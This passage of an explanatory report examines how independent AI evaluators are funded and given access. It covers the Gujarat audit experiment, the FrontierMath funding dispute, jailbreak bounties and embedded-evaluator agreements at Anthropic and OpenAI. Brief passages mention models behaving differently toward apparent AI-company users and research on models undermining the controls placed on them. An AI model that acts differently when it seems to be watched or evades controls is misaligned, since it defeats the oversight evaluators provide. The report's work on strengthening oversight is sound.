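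The new rules cut such false readings by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but some misreporting continued. Auditors still placed 39% of plants just below the limit for particles, compared with 14% in the colleges' readings.

Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest auditors. The higher fee alone did not make honesty more profitable either. The researchers estimated that a proper audit cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than the usual practice, while the new fee was only about 21,000 rupees higher than the usual price.

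About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the clear improvement was in water pollution. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This fits the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. It had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants in the year before the study, so plants had good reason to fear an accurate report.

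The size of this effect is less certain than the change in reporting. A few plants under the old rules had extremely high readings. When the top 1% of readings were capped, the estimated reduction fell from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers thought the extreme readings were genuine, because those plants had long records of violations.

### What the experiment cannot separate

Duflo and colleagues introduced the new rules as a package and had too few plants to test each rule separately, so their results don't show what would happen if only the payer changed. They argue that the rules depend on one another. If a central pool paid the auditors but plants still chose them, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. If the researchers assigned auditors at random but paid them too little, the auditors would have to skip measurements. Without repeat readings, a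 plant could quietly bribe whichever auditor it got.

There is weaker evidence about two of the parts. When the accuracy payments began, reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend at the other plants. The timing suggests that the payments helped, though something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors also seemed to report more accurately at plants under the old rules if the colleges had recently checked their work. Both results concern checking or rewarding accuracy, so they don't directly support a reform that changes only who pays the auditor.

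Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to disclose their financial relationships, work on standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Gujarat's original rules had safeguards too. They limited how long an auditor could serve the same plant and threatened dishonest auditors with the loss of their certificates, but they did not prevent widespread false reports while plants continued to choose and pay their auditors.

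The improvement may be smaller in AI. Plants, auditors and the regulator all told the researchers beforehand that the old audits were unreliable, so there was a lot to improve. An AI evaluator that publishes its methods and wants a good scientific reputation may have less opportunity, or less desire, to mislead.

AI evaluations would also be harder to repeat than pollution measurements. If an auditor reports 100 units of a pollutant and a college finds 200 a few days later, the auditor has to explain the difference. But if one evaluator finds that a model completes 20% of a set of hacking tasks and another finds 35%, the second may have given the model better tools. Paying the first evaluator for agreement with the second might encourage it to copy standard methods and avoid unusual tests that could reveal something new.

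Random assignment also works best with many auditors who can do the same job. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second. In AI, few organisations can test whether an advanced model would deceive its developer, and some specialise in only one kind of danger. The regulator in Gujarat could also punish a plant for a bad result, while many AI evaluators can only publish a bad result, and only if their contracts let them.

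### Credit ratings and company accounts

A credit rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The borrower, known as the issuer, usually pays for the rating, although investors rely on it. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of whether this affects the ratings.

Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. The agencies' methods might differ enough to produce a gap, but that is a less likely explanation for this pattern.

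Griffin and Tang compared how two teams at a single rating agency assessed CDOs, which are complicated bundles of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them, and the difference between the teams' assessments predicted later downgrades. This suggests that an organisation can have people who know the right answer and still publish a more favourable one.

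Regulators have tended to limit these conflicts without removing them. A 2008 agreement between New York's attorney general and the rating agencies required issuers to pay in advance. An issuer could no longer withhold the fee because it disliked the rating, but it could still take its next bond to another agency.

American accounting followed a similar course. After the failures at Enron and other companies whose auditors had approved misleading accounts, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Three former heads of the US financial markets regulator recommended requiring companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt this, and companies still choose and pay their auditors.

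Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar overseer for AI that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. Evidence that the PCAOB's inspections improved audits would support that proposal, but it would not show whether the source of payment does harm, because the PCAOB added supervision without changing how auditors are paid. The Gujarat experiment comes closer to testing the effect of payment. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of such auditors.

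### OpenAI and FrontierMath

AI has had a similar dispute, over a company's funding of a benchmark rather than an audit. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, announced FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had answered 25.2% of them correctly, up from a previous best of 2.0%. The public learned only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

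The online post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* drew attention to this and noted that the first four versions of Epoch's paper had not acknowledged OpenAI's support. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, the post also said that the more than 60 mathematicians who helped write the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. By 21 January 2025, the business press was covering the affair, in Meyer (2025), *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*.

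Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes Epoch's agreement with OpenAI, which commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI could see the questions and solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was still preparing as a separate test. Epoch could test any company's model on the benchmark and publish the results, but needed written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, which it requested before announcing the benchmark in November and received shortly before OpenAI announced o3.

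Epoch acknowledged that the contract had allowed it to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying. It promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly.

None of this shows that o3's score was wrong. OpenAI had reportedly agreed, though only verbally, not to train its models on the problems. According to The Decoder, Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote that he believed OpenAI had reported the score accurately, but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested o3 on problems whose solutions OpenAI did not have. The mathematicians had a separate complaint, because some might have refused to write problems for an AI company whether or not it used them fairly.

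The 50 separate problems can reveal only a large unfair advantage. Suppose o3 solved 25% of the 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI had, and the other 50 were equally hard. Even if having the solutions gave it no advantage, its score on the 50 could easily fall anywhere between about 13% and 37% by chance. A score of 5% would be strong evidence that having the solutions had helped, but 20% would mean little. OpenAI was also due to receive the questions for these 50 problems, so it could in principle have hired mathematicians to solve them.

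Epoch AI has continued to work for AI companies. Its *Funders* lists projects for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, including a 2026 OpenAI project to audit FrontierMath's data. Epoch says that before accepting such work it asks whether it will have full editorial independence, and that it tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants to avoid subsidising its clients. Readers can see from the list which companies might have influenced Epoch's work, but not whether any did.

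### What evaluators accept from developers

Organisations that evaluate advanced AI have quite different rules about payment. METR accepts free tokens from AI companies but no money. METR's *Featured Research* lists 22 assessments and marks 19 as partnerships with a company. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download. METR therefore still depends on companies' cooperation for most of its assessments, even though it refuses payment.

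METR has also tightened its rule on personal gifts. Barnes once wrote that it was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any donation made by, or at the direction of, an employee of a frontier AI company. Barnes wrote that, even with its independent funding, METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives", and she gave the free model access that companies gave it as an example.

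Apollo Research generally asks developers to pay the market price for its work. It refuses contracts in which payment depends on the result, and it accepts no separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a company cannot work on its evaluation. It published these rules in November 2025.

Two months later Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a business with a declared social purpose, and setting up a separate team to build safety products, starting with software that monitors AI agents. A developer might then buy both evaluations and software from Apollo, and the evaluation fees may come to matter less to Apollo than the product sales that could follow. Accounting has faced the same problem, and American law now restricts the other services that auditors may sell to the companies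 they audit. Apollo says it has adopted governance measures to keep to its mission.

Miles Brundage launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to shape the market for audits rather than sell them. Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, enough for 14 staff for two years. Its donors included Coefficient Giving, current and former employees below executive level at AI companies, and a company that insures AI risks.

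According to MINT's news digest *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, AVERI refuses money from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts free use of several companies' models. In August 2026, AVERI reported on a trial evaluation of a Google model, for which it took no payment.

| Organisation | Payment for evaluating a developer's models | Other support | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
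| METR | None for risk assessments | Free tokens; no gifts from frontier-company employees | METR |
| Apollo Research | Market price, whatever the result | No separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates | Apollo Research |
| AVERI | None for its trial with Google | Free use of models; gifts from non-executive employees | MINT; Kahn |
| Epoch AI | Has charged for evaluations and benchmarks | Mostly donations | Epoch AI |

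An evaluator that works for free may also save the developer money it would have spent on testing. FAR.AI, another non-profit research organisation, explains in *We are committed to transparency* that it charges for its services to avoid subsidising private companies, though it offers discounts to charities and public bodies.

Charging solves that problem but creates a risk of bias, which probably grows with how much the evaluator needs the client. A firm can more easily lose a developer that provides 5% of its income than one that provides 60%. Strobl and Xia found evidence of this effect in credit ratings, where the gap between ratings widened when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Evaluators could publish each developer's share of their income, including the value of free tokens, without revealing the price of any contract.

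### Other ways to pay

Brundage has suggested two alternatives in which the industry would still pay for audits. Developers could contribute to a common fund, or they could pay for their own audits without choosing the auditors. MINT reports that he was most confident that the field should choose a policy deliberately. Otherwise, he thinks, auditors may gradually come to rely on the companies they audit and lower their standards, as he thinks happened in financial auditing.

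If the fund came from a levy on revenue, even a low rate would raise useful sums. At 0.01%, a developer with $20 billion in annual sales would pay $2 million a year. A developer with no sales, such as Safe Superintelligence, would pay nothing, but the fund could still pay for its audit. A levy would also solve the free-rider problem, because no developer could leave the cost to its rivals.

If developers paid auditors through a common fund, no single developer could reward a lenient auditor, but developers who controlled the fund could agree to hire lenient ones. Someone independent would have to run the fund, and contributions would have to be compulsory so that a developer couldn't stop paying after a bad report.

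Letting a regulator choose the auditor while the developer pays would come closer to the Gujarat reform. Duflo and colleagues explain why the regulator would also have to set the fee. If the fee were too low, auditors would do less thorough work. If it were negotiable, an auditor could demand a large payment for a good report, because the company could no longer switch to another auditor.

The shortage of evaluators would make random selection less effective. With only three qualified evaluators, a developer would get the same one the following year a third of the time, and its managers could look forward to working with an agreeable auditor again. Evaluators might also hope to work for the developer later. Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods, which address that problem directly, whoever pays for the audit.

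A regulator could instead pay auditors out of taxes. This would remove the developer's control over the money, but some governments want to attract AI companies, and their officials might prefer lenient audits. The Gujarat experiment does not show how well a regulator would run such a system, because the researchers raised the money and assigned the auditors themselves. Before the experiment, the regulator reviewed audits mostly as a formality, partly because it did not trust them.

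Insurers might also pay for audits or require them, as they have done with product testing in other industries. Brundage told Kahn that insurers could demand an audit before covering an AI company or a business that relies heavily on AI. An insurer has a financial reason to want an accurate audit, since it may have to pay for harm caused by problems that a lenient auditor missed.

But an insurer usually pays no more than the policy limit. If a policy covers $100 million and an accident causes $10 billion of damage, the insurer pays 1% of the cost. It would have good reason to pay for an audit of common, moderately expensive failures, but much less reason to look hard for failures that could cause a catastrophe. Insurers also compete for customers, so one that insists on a demanding audit may lose business to one that doesn't.

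The AI Underwriting Company, the insurer that donated to AVERI, also writes standards for AI systems. Brundage said the company valued audits as a way to check compliance with those standards. That is a sensible reason to donate, but the company also stands to gain if customers come to expect audits against its standards.

### Whether charitable money is independent

In November 2026, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argued in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that refusing developers' money does not make an evaluator independent. Bak-Coleman was responding to an open letter on embedded evaluators from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 organisations. The letter said that AI companies should rely on "meaningfully independent" evaluators.

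Bak-Coleman traced the money and careers behind the Forum's members. As he describes it, billionaires invest in AI companies and give to charities, many of them connected with effective altruism. Those charities fund the evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who heads the evaluator Guidelight. Hedley earlier advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, worked at a Georgetown University research centre, and ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, a charitable adviser whose pooled funds have also supported METR.

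Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell, and a charity with ties to oil money funded the groups that inspected them. He also applies METR's own conflict-of-interest policy to the Forum's members. The policy's test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust an assessment materially less. He thinks many people would.

Epoch AI's donor list shows how concentrated charitable funding can be. Coefficient Giving gave about $48 million of the roughly $50 million in large donations whose amounts Epoch lists, including $22.7 million in October 2026. The list leaves out small gifts and fees for commissioned work, but few clients could threaten Epoch's budget as much as this donor could. Epoch also invests some of its own funds in AI and semiconductor shares, so it gains directly when the industry does well.

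Bak-Coleman documents connections, which are not evidence that anyone changed a finding. It's also unclear how funding would bias findings. Donors who own AI shares may prefer reassuring reports, those who fear that AI could cause human extinction may prefer alarming ones, and some donors may fit both descriptions. In the oil example, people would know what result to suspect, but with AI they might have to look for exaggerated dangers from one evaluator and overlooked dangers from another.

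METR's ban on gifts from company employees answers part of the objection, but it does not cover a wealthy investor who has never worked for an AI company, or a charity whose money came from one. Bak-Coleman expects evaluators to reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold theirs. He says this misses his point, which is about the structure as a whole and whether the public will trust it.

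His standard would be very hard to meet. A levy would also use AI companies' money, and many people skilled enough to evaluate advanced models learned how at those companies. An evaluator could still reduce the influence of any one source. A donor who commits money for five years and cannot withdraw it has much less power over next month's report than a client deciding whether to renew a contract. Public funding would also help with trust, provided officials could not cut it off after an embarrassing result.

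### A trial of payment rules

A trial could separate the effects of the changes that were made together in Gujarat. Firms that sell hiring software or customer-service agents would make better subjects than developers of the most advanced models, because there are far more such firms. The organisers would randomly divide willing firms into three groups. In the first, each firm would choose and pay its auditor. In the second, the firm would pay, but the organisers would assign the auditor at random. In the third, the organisers would assign the auditor and pay from a common fund. The fee would be the same in all three groups, and half the firms and auditors in each group would know in advance that a second team might repeat the tests.

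The organisers would then secretly retest systems in every group and count false passes, meaning systems that an auditor approved but that failed the same standard on retesting. Comparing firms that chose and paid their auditors with firms that paid an assigned auditor would show the effect of choice. Comparing firms that paid an assigned auditor with firms whose audits were paid for by the common fund would show the effect of payment alone.

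An auditor might also miss faults through lack of skill. To allow for this, every auditor would first test a practice system in which the organisers had planted ten faults. If an auditor found nine of them but regularly missed similar ones in clients' systems, bias would be a more likely explanation than incompetence.

If false passes were as common as in Gujarat (29%), the organisers would need about 150 firms in each group for a good chance of detecting a fall to 15%, and about 450 in each to detect a fall to 21%.

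There are too few developers of advanced models for a trial of that size, but two evaluators could test each new model separately, one paid by the developer and the other by an independent fund. They would swap roles at the next release, so that a difference in skill would not look like an effect of payment. If whichever evaluator the developer was paying reported fewer serious faults in 15 of 20 releases, the result would be hard to attribute to chance, which would favour the developer at least that strongly only about 2% of the time. To test Bak-Coleman's objection, the organisers could add a third evaluator with public funding and no donors who hold AI shares, and compare its findings with those of evaluators who rely on charity.

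## Whether access, legal protection and bounties matter more than grants

Even an evaluator with ample independent funding needs a developer's permission to test an unreleased model. The developer decides when testing starts, which version the evaluator sees and how much of the results others may read. People who test released products don't need an invitation, but a company can close their accounts or threaten to sue them. Grants pay for staff and computing but don't remove these obstacles.

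### Days of testing on a shared connection

In the summer of 2026, some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time to study models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often had to share a single connection with other testers. Developers limit how many requests each connection accepts, so testers reached the limit before they could finish a large evaluation.

Suppose an evaluator has 200 tasks, wants eight attempts at each, and needs 50 requests to the model per attempt, or 80,000 requests in total. If the connection is limited to ten requests a minute, an evaluator working alone would need just under six days. Three evaluators sharing it equally would each need almost 17 days, so in a five-day window each would complete about 30% of the attempts. A larger grant would not help, so each evaluator would have to drop tasks or make fewer attempts at each, and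 would then be more likely to miss a failure that happens only occasionally.

Even a long period of access just before release may come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a model can do serious harm inside the company long before the public can use it, and that the danger depends partly on how the company monitors the model. The July attack on Hugging Face happened much earlier in development, so tests of a finished model could not have caught it. Apollo wants to work inside AI companies, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the attack supports it.

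The investigation that followed was also short of time. OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit examine its records. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they initially had two days on site, and later visits brought the total to six. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. METR had just announced its $71 million in commitments, so a lack of money probably didn't limit the time on site. A bigger team could have read more in six days, but it would have needed OpenAI's permission.

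### Staying on good terms

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". He thought this explained the short windows and limited connections.

Evaluators can face this pressure even when they aren't paid. Suppose an unpaid evaluator expects a developer to invite it back 90% of the time after a mild report and 60% of the time after a harsh one. Its chance of being invited back three times in a row is 73% if all its reports are mild and 22% if they are all harsh. An evaluator that cares only about safety might then soften a report because it expects to prevent more harm by keeping its access than by making one criticism as strongly as possible.

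Developers' private contracts with evaluators can restrict criticism more directly. Brundage and colleagues found that developers can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave METR their most capable internal models and then approved which non-public information it could disclose. In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because the companies feared leaks of trade secrets (*Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*).

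Chan's remark is good evidence that evaluators feel this pressure, but it doesn't show that anyone has changed a finding. METR's experience with OpenAI suggests a critical report doesn't have to end a relationship. METR published its account of the Hugging Face attack in August, and OpenAI signed another agreement with it in November. But OpenAI was under intense public scrutiny by then, and people would have noticed if it had dropped METR. A less prominent company might stop working with a small evaluator that criticised it.

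### Legal risks for uninvited testers

Most outside red-teamers have no agreement with the developer and use ordinary accounts to try to make the product misbehave. Terms of service commonly forbid users from bypassing safeguards or producing harmful material, and a red-teamer may have to do both. Companies enforce these rules partly to stop criminals, whose requests can look much like a researcher's. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, banned the artist Reid Southen while he was investigating whether the generator reproduced stills from films.

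Testers may also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against unauthorised access to computers. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to bring charges under it for good-faith security research. Companies can still sue, however, and checking a chatbot for biased or dangerous answers may not count as security research.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asked developers to make two promises to people who test in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. A legal safe harbour would protect testers from lawsuits, and a technical safe harbour would protect them from losing their accounts. The paper also called for someone other than the company to help decide who qualified. Otherwise a company could promise to protect good-faith research and then decide that its critics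 were acting in bad faith. A university could vouch for researchers in advance, for example, or an independent reviewer could hear appeals against account suspensions.

The main objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Advance approval would prevent much of this, but it favours people at well-known institutions. Brundage and colleagues recommend narrower safe harbours that apply only to auditors who follow established practices. They also want to avoid a "liability gap", in which a careless tester harms somebody and nobody has to pay for the harm.

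*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) addresses how testers report the flaws they find. Software companies have well-established channels for security reports, but a tester who finds that a model gives dangerous medical advice may not know whom to tell. The paper proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, company programmes that accept reports about more than security, and a shared centre that passes each report to everyone affected. The centre matters because one flaw, such as a jailbreak, can affect models from several companies. If the tester tells only one of them, that company may fix and announce the flaw while the others are still exposed.

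Companies have adopted these ideas only in part. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised legal protection to security researchers who follow their disclosure policies, but these promises cover ordinary software flaws more clearly than harmful answers from a model. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt. The same month, Brundage and colleagues still listed safe harbours among the steps developers and policymakers needed to take.

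### What bug bounties pay for

A bug bounty gives outsiders permission to test and a reason to do it. The company announces who may take part, which systems they may attack, what counts as a finding, how much it will pay and when participants may publish. It pays only for findings, so participants bear the cost of unsuccessful searches.

What a bounty rewards largely determines what people look for. When OpenAI started its bounty in 2023, it offered $200 to $20,000 for security flaws and excluded jailbreaks. It raised the maximum to $100,000 in 2025. That year Google began a separate programme for its AI products, with rewards of up to $30,000, but it also excluded jailbreaks and asked people to report harmful content through the product's feedback button. These programmes were useful for protecting accounts and data, but they did not reward people for studying how the models behaved.

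Anthropic has paid for jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes a programme to test the filters of that name, in which the company offered up to $15,000 to anyone who found a single method that would get the model to answer all ten of a set of forbidden questions. None of the 183 participants found one in roughly 3,000 hours of attempts, although that version of the system also refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a more usable version to the public for a week. Four of the 339 participants got through all eight levels, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. It estimated that participants spent 3,700 hours in total, so the prizes came to about $15 an hour, all of which went to about 1% of participants.

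Anthropic learned a lot for what it spent, but few people could earn a living this way. The same is true in software security. Ellis and colleagues (2018) studied 61 bounty programmes on HackerOne and another at Facebook, and found that even the most productive participants averaged less than $40,000 a year from bounties. Sridhar and Ng (2021) estimated in *Hacking for Good* that raising bounties by 10% brought in only 1 to 2% more reports, and concluded that many participants cared more about experience, reputation or the challenge than about money. If AI testers are similar, permission to test may attract more of them than higher prizes would.

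Bounties also work best when they are new. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart et al., 2017) found that participants quickly report the easy flaws and then tend to move to newer programmes, where they have a better chance of a reward. A company that wants people to keep looking for obscure faults has to raise its rewards, bring in new participants or pay someone for their time.

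Bounties can't answer some important questions. Outsiders can't see a company's internal monitoring, so they can't win a prize for discovering that it leaves out half of the company's internal agents. Bounties also don't reward someone who carefully establishes that a safeguard works. Disclosure terms can keep even successful attacks secret. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a jailbreak that defeated its safeguards on biological questions, but it chose the participants and required them to sign confidentiality agreements. Secrecy was reasonable for that subject, but it meant outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's account of the results.

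### The September promises

Embedded evaluators work inside the company and so avoid many of these limits. On 12 September 2026 Amodei proposed them as a way to verify that AI companies were slowing down. Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Amodei said evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Altman promised the same day that evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access".

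Six days later the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), with more than 100 signatories. It set five conditions:

- Evaluators must be independent and control what they write. They cannot have other significant business with the company or accept payment that depends on their findings.
- Each company should bring in several organisations with different expertise and let them say publicly where they disagree.
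- Evaluators should disclose their methods, findings and terms of access. Companies may redact information only for a limited time and for specific reasons, such as security or privacy.
- Companies must not retaliate over unflattering conclusions, including by suing, and evaluators need funding that will continue if a company is angry with them.
- Evaluators should get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff.

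Some signatories lead organisations that hoped to do this work, so they would benefit if companies agreed. But the conditions, especially the one on other business, also limit the evaluators. For example, Apollo sells software for monitoring AI agents, and might have to choose between selling it to a developer and evaluating that developer.

On 22 September OpenAI published four areas it wanted assessors to examine and seven principles for how they should work. The principles include time for the company to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Software companies often ask security researchers for the same, and researchers commonly set a deadline, often 90 days, so that a company cannot delay publication indefinitely.

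Working inside a company may make evaluators less critical. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who get a desk and go for drinks with the staff find it hard to criticise people who are almost friends. He still thinks auditors need access to people above all, because even a million documents are useless with nobody to explain them. Companies could reduce the risk by rotating evaluators, although new ones would need time to learn how the company works.

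Treating an evaluator as an employee might also change how the model behaves. Transluce reported in August that models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be, and were more cautious with users who seemed to be from AI companies. The effects were small on average, but an evaluator testing a model from inside a company should still repeat some tests while appearing to be an ordinary customer.

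### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. According to Reuters, the six people have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly object to.

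The terms soon had a serious test in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

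Readers therefore know that important evidence is missing, but they can't judge how well it supports METR's conclusions. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Even so, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says the report raised concern about AI systems building more powerful successors, and that some people in the field called for new regulation in response. The public would probably have learned much less from testing the released model.

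A company could let a second evaluator read the unredacted report and say whether the evidence supports the conclusions. This would reveal nothing more to competitors, and readers would no longer have to rely on one organisation's judgement.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's promise led to a dispute before any evaluators had moved in. On 8 October, safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang said publicly that OpenAI had fired them the week before. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but had given no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed OpenAI had really fired him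 because he had warned for months that it was losing its ability to monitor what AI agents think.

Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and had implied that he leaked its intellectual property. He denied it and called the reason a pretext, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Wang warned that remaining staff would conclude they could lose their jobs for raising concerns or working closely with outsiders.

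OpenAI rejected this account. In a statement that Financial Express published in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the breach went beyond what they had described in their letter to its oversight bodies. It also said that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns, and that it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors.

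OpenAI did not say what information it accused the researchers of mishandling, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job is to explain internal systems to investigators could easily say more than a policy allows, and a company annoyed by the investigation might enforce that policy more strictly than usual. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to pull back from METR, but OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR the following month.

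The dismissals could reduce evaluators' access whichever account of them is right. In a post quoted by CNBC, Balesni said his former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. Employees who aren't sure which conversations are allowed will probably volunteer nothing. A company could reduce this fear by giving staff written rules on what they may tell an embedded evaluator, and by having someone outside management review any dismissal that involves such a conversation.

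### What OpenAI's contracts allow

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms of these agreements vary considerably, and most are narrower than those of METR's agreement with Anthropic.

| Evaluator and company | People and time | Limits on access | Limits on publication | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
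| METR at Anthropic | Six people | No customer data, privileged legal information or model architecture | Narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly | Reuters |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Reviewing one chapter of a risk report | Narrowly defined investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval | Reuters |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | OpenAI can withhold information for security, technical or intellectual-property reasons | Redactions of confidential information, but not for being unfavourable | Mother Jones; thezvi |
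| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models and selected internal tests | Redactions, and no results about internal-only models | Transluce |

Apollo will study whether models try to undermine the systems meant to control them. OpenAI has approved a list of employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, OpenAI must be involved before they have a substantive conversation, according to NPR. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. This rule prevents Apollo from publishing rumours, but employees will know that the company may learn what they said.

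Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually frank about the pilot's terms. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and decides whether to grant requests for further access. Transluce takes no payment and can appeal to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report. But it cannot publish results about the internal models, which outsiders cannot otherwise test because only employees can use them. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's and hopes for broader access in early 2027.

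METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI acknowledged that this would be narrower than the assessment METR had proposed in October. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi thinks this looks more like contract work than independent assessment.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to OpenAI employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. She considers interviews important because employees can tell evaluators what they have missed. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

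These terms fall short of "employee-like access", as Transluce's description of its pilot confirms. They still give outsiders more access than most had before, including to unreleased models and records of training. OpenAI also let Apollo and Transluce disclose the limits on their work, which makes it easier to hold the company to its promise of broader access.

### How to tell whether access is the limit

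The agreements of late 2026 offer some evidence that lack of access limits evaluators more than lack of money. METR had funding and a detailed plan for assessing OpenAI, but got permission for only part of it. Small teams with good access have also found a lot quickly. For example, one METR employee found several weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring system in three weeks. But evaluators are also short of skilled people, so METR might have struggled to staff its full plan even if OpenAI had agreed to it.

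Transluce has promised to report what access it requested and what OpenAI approved or declined. Other evaluators could do the same, and also give the reason for each planned test they didn't run. For example, a group of evaluators might plan 40 tests and complete 15. If 14 of the other 25 were dropped because companies refused access, six for lack of time, four for lack of staff and one for lack of money, another grant would achieve very little. The evaluators would have to write their plans before negotiating with companies, because otherwise they might leave out tests they expected a company to refuse.

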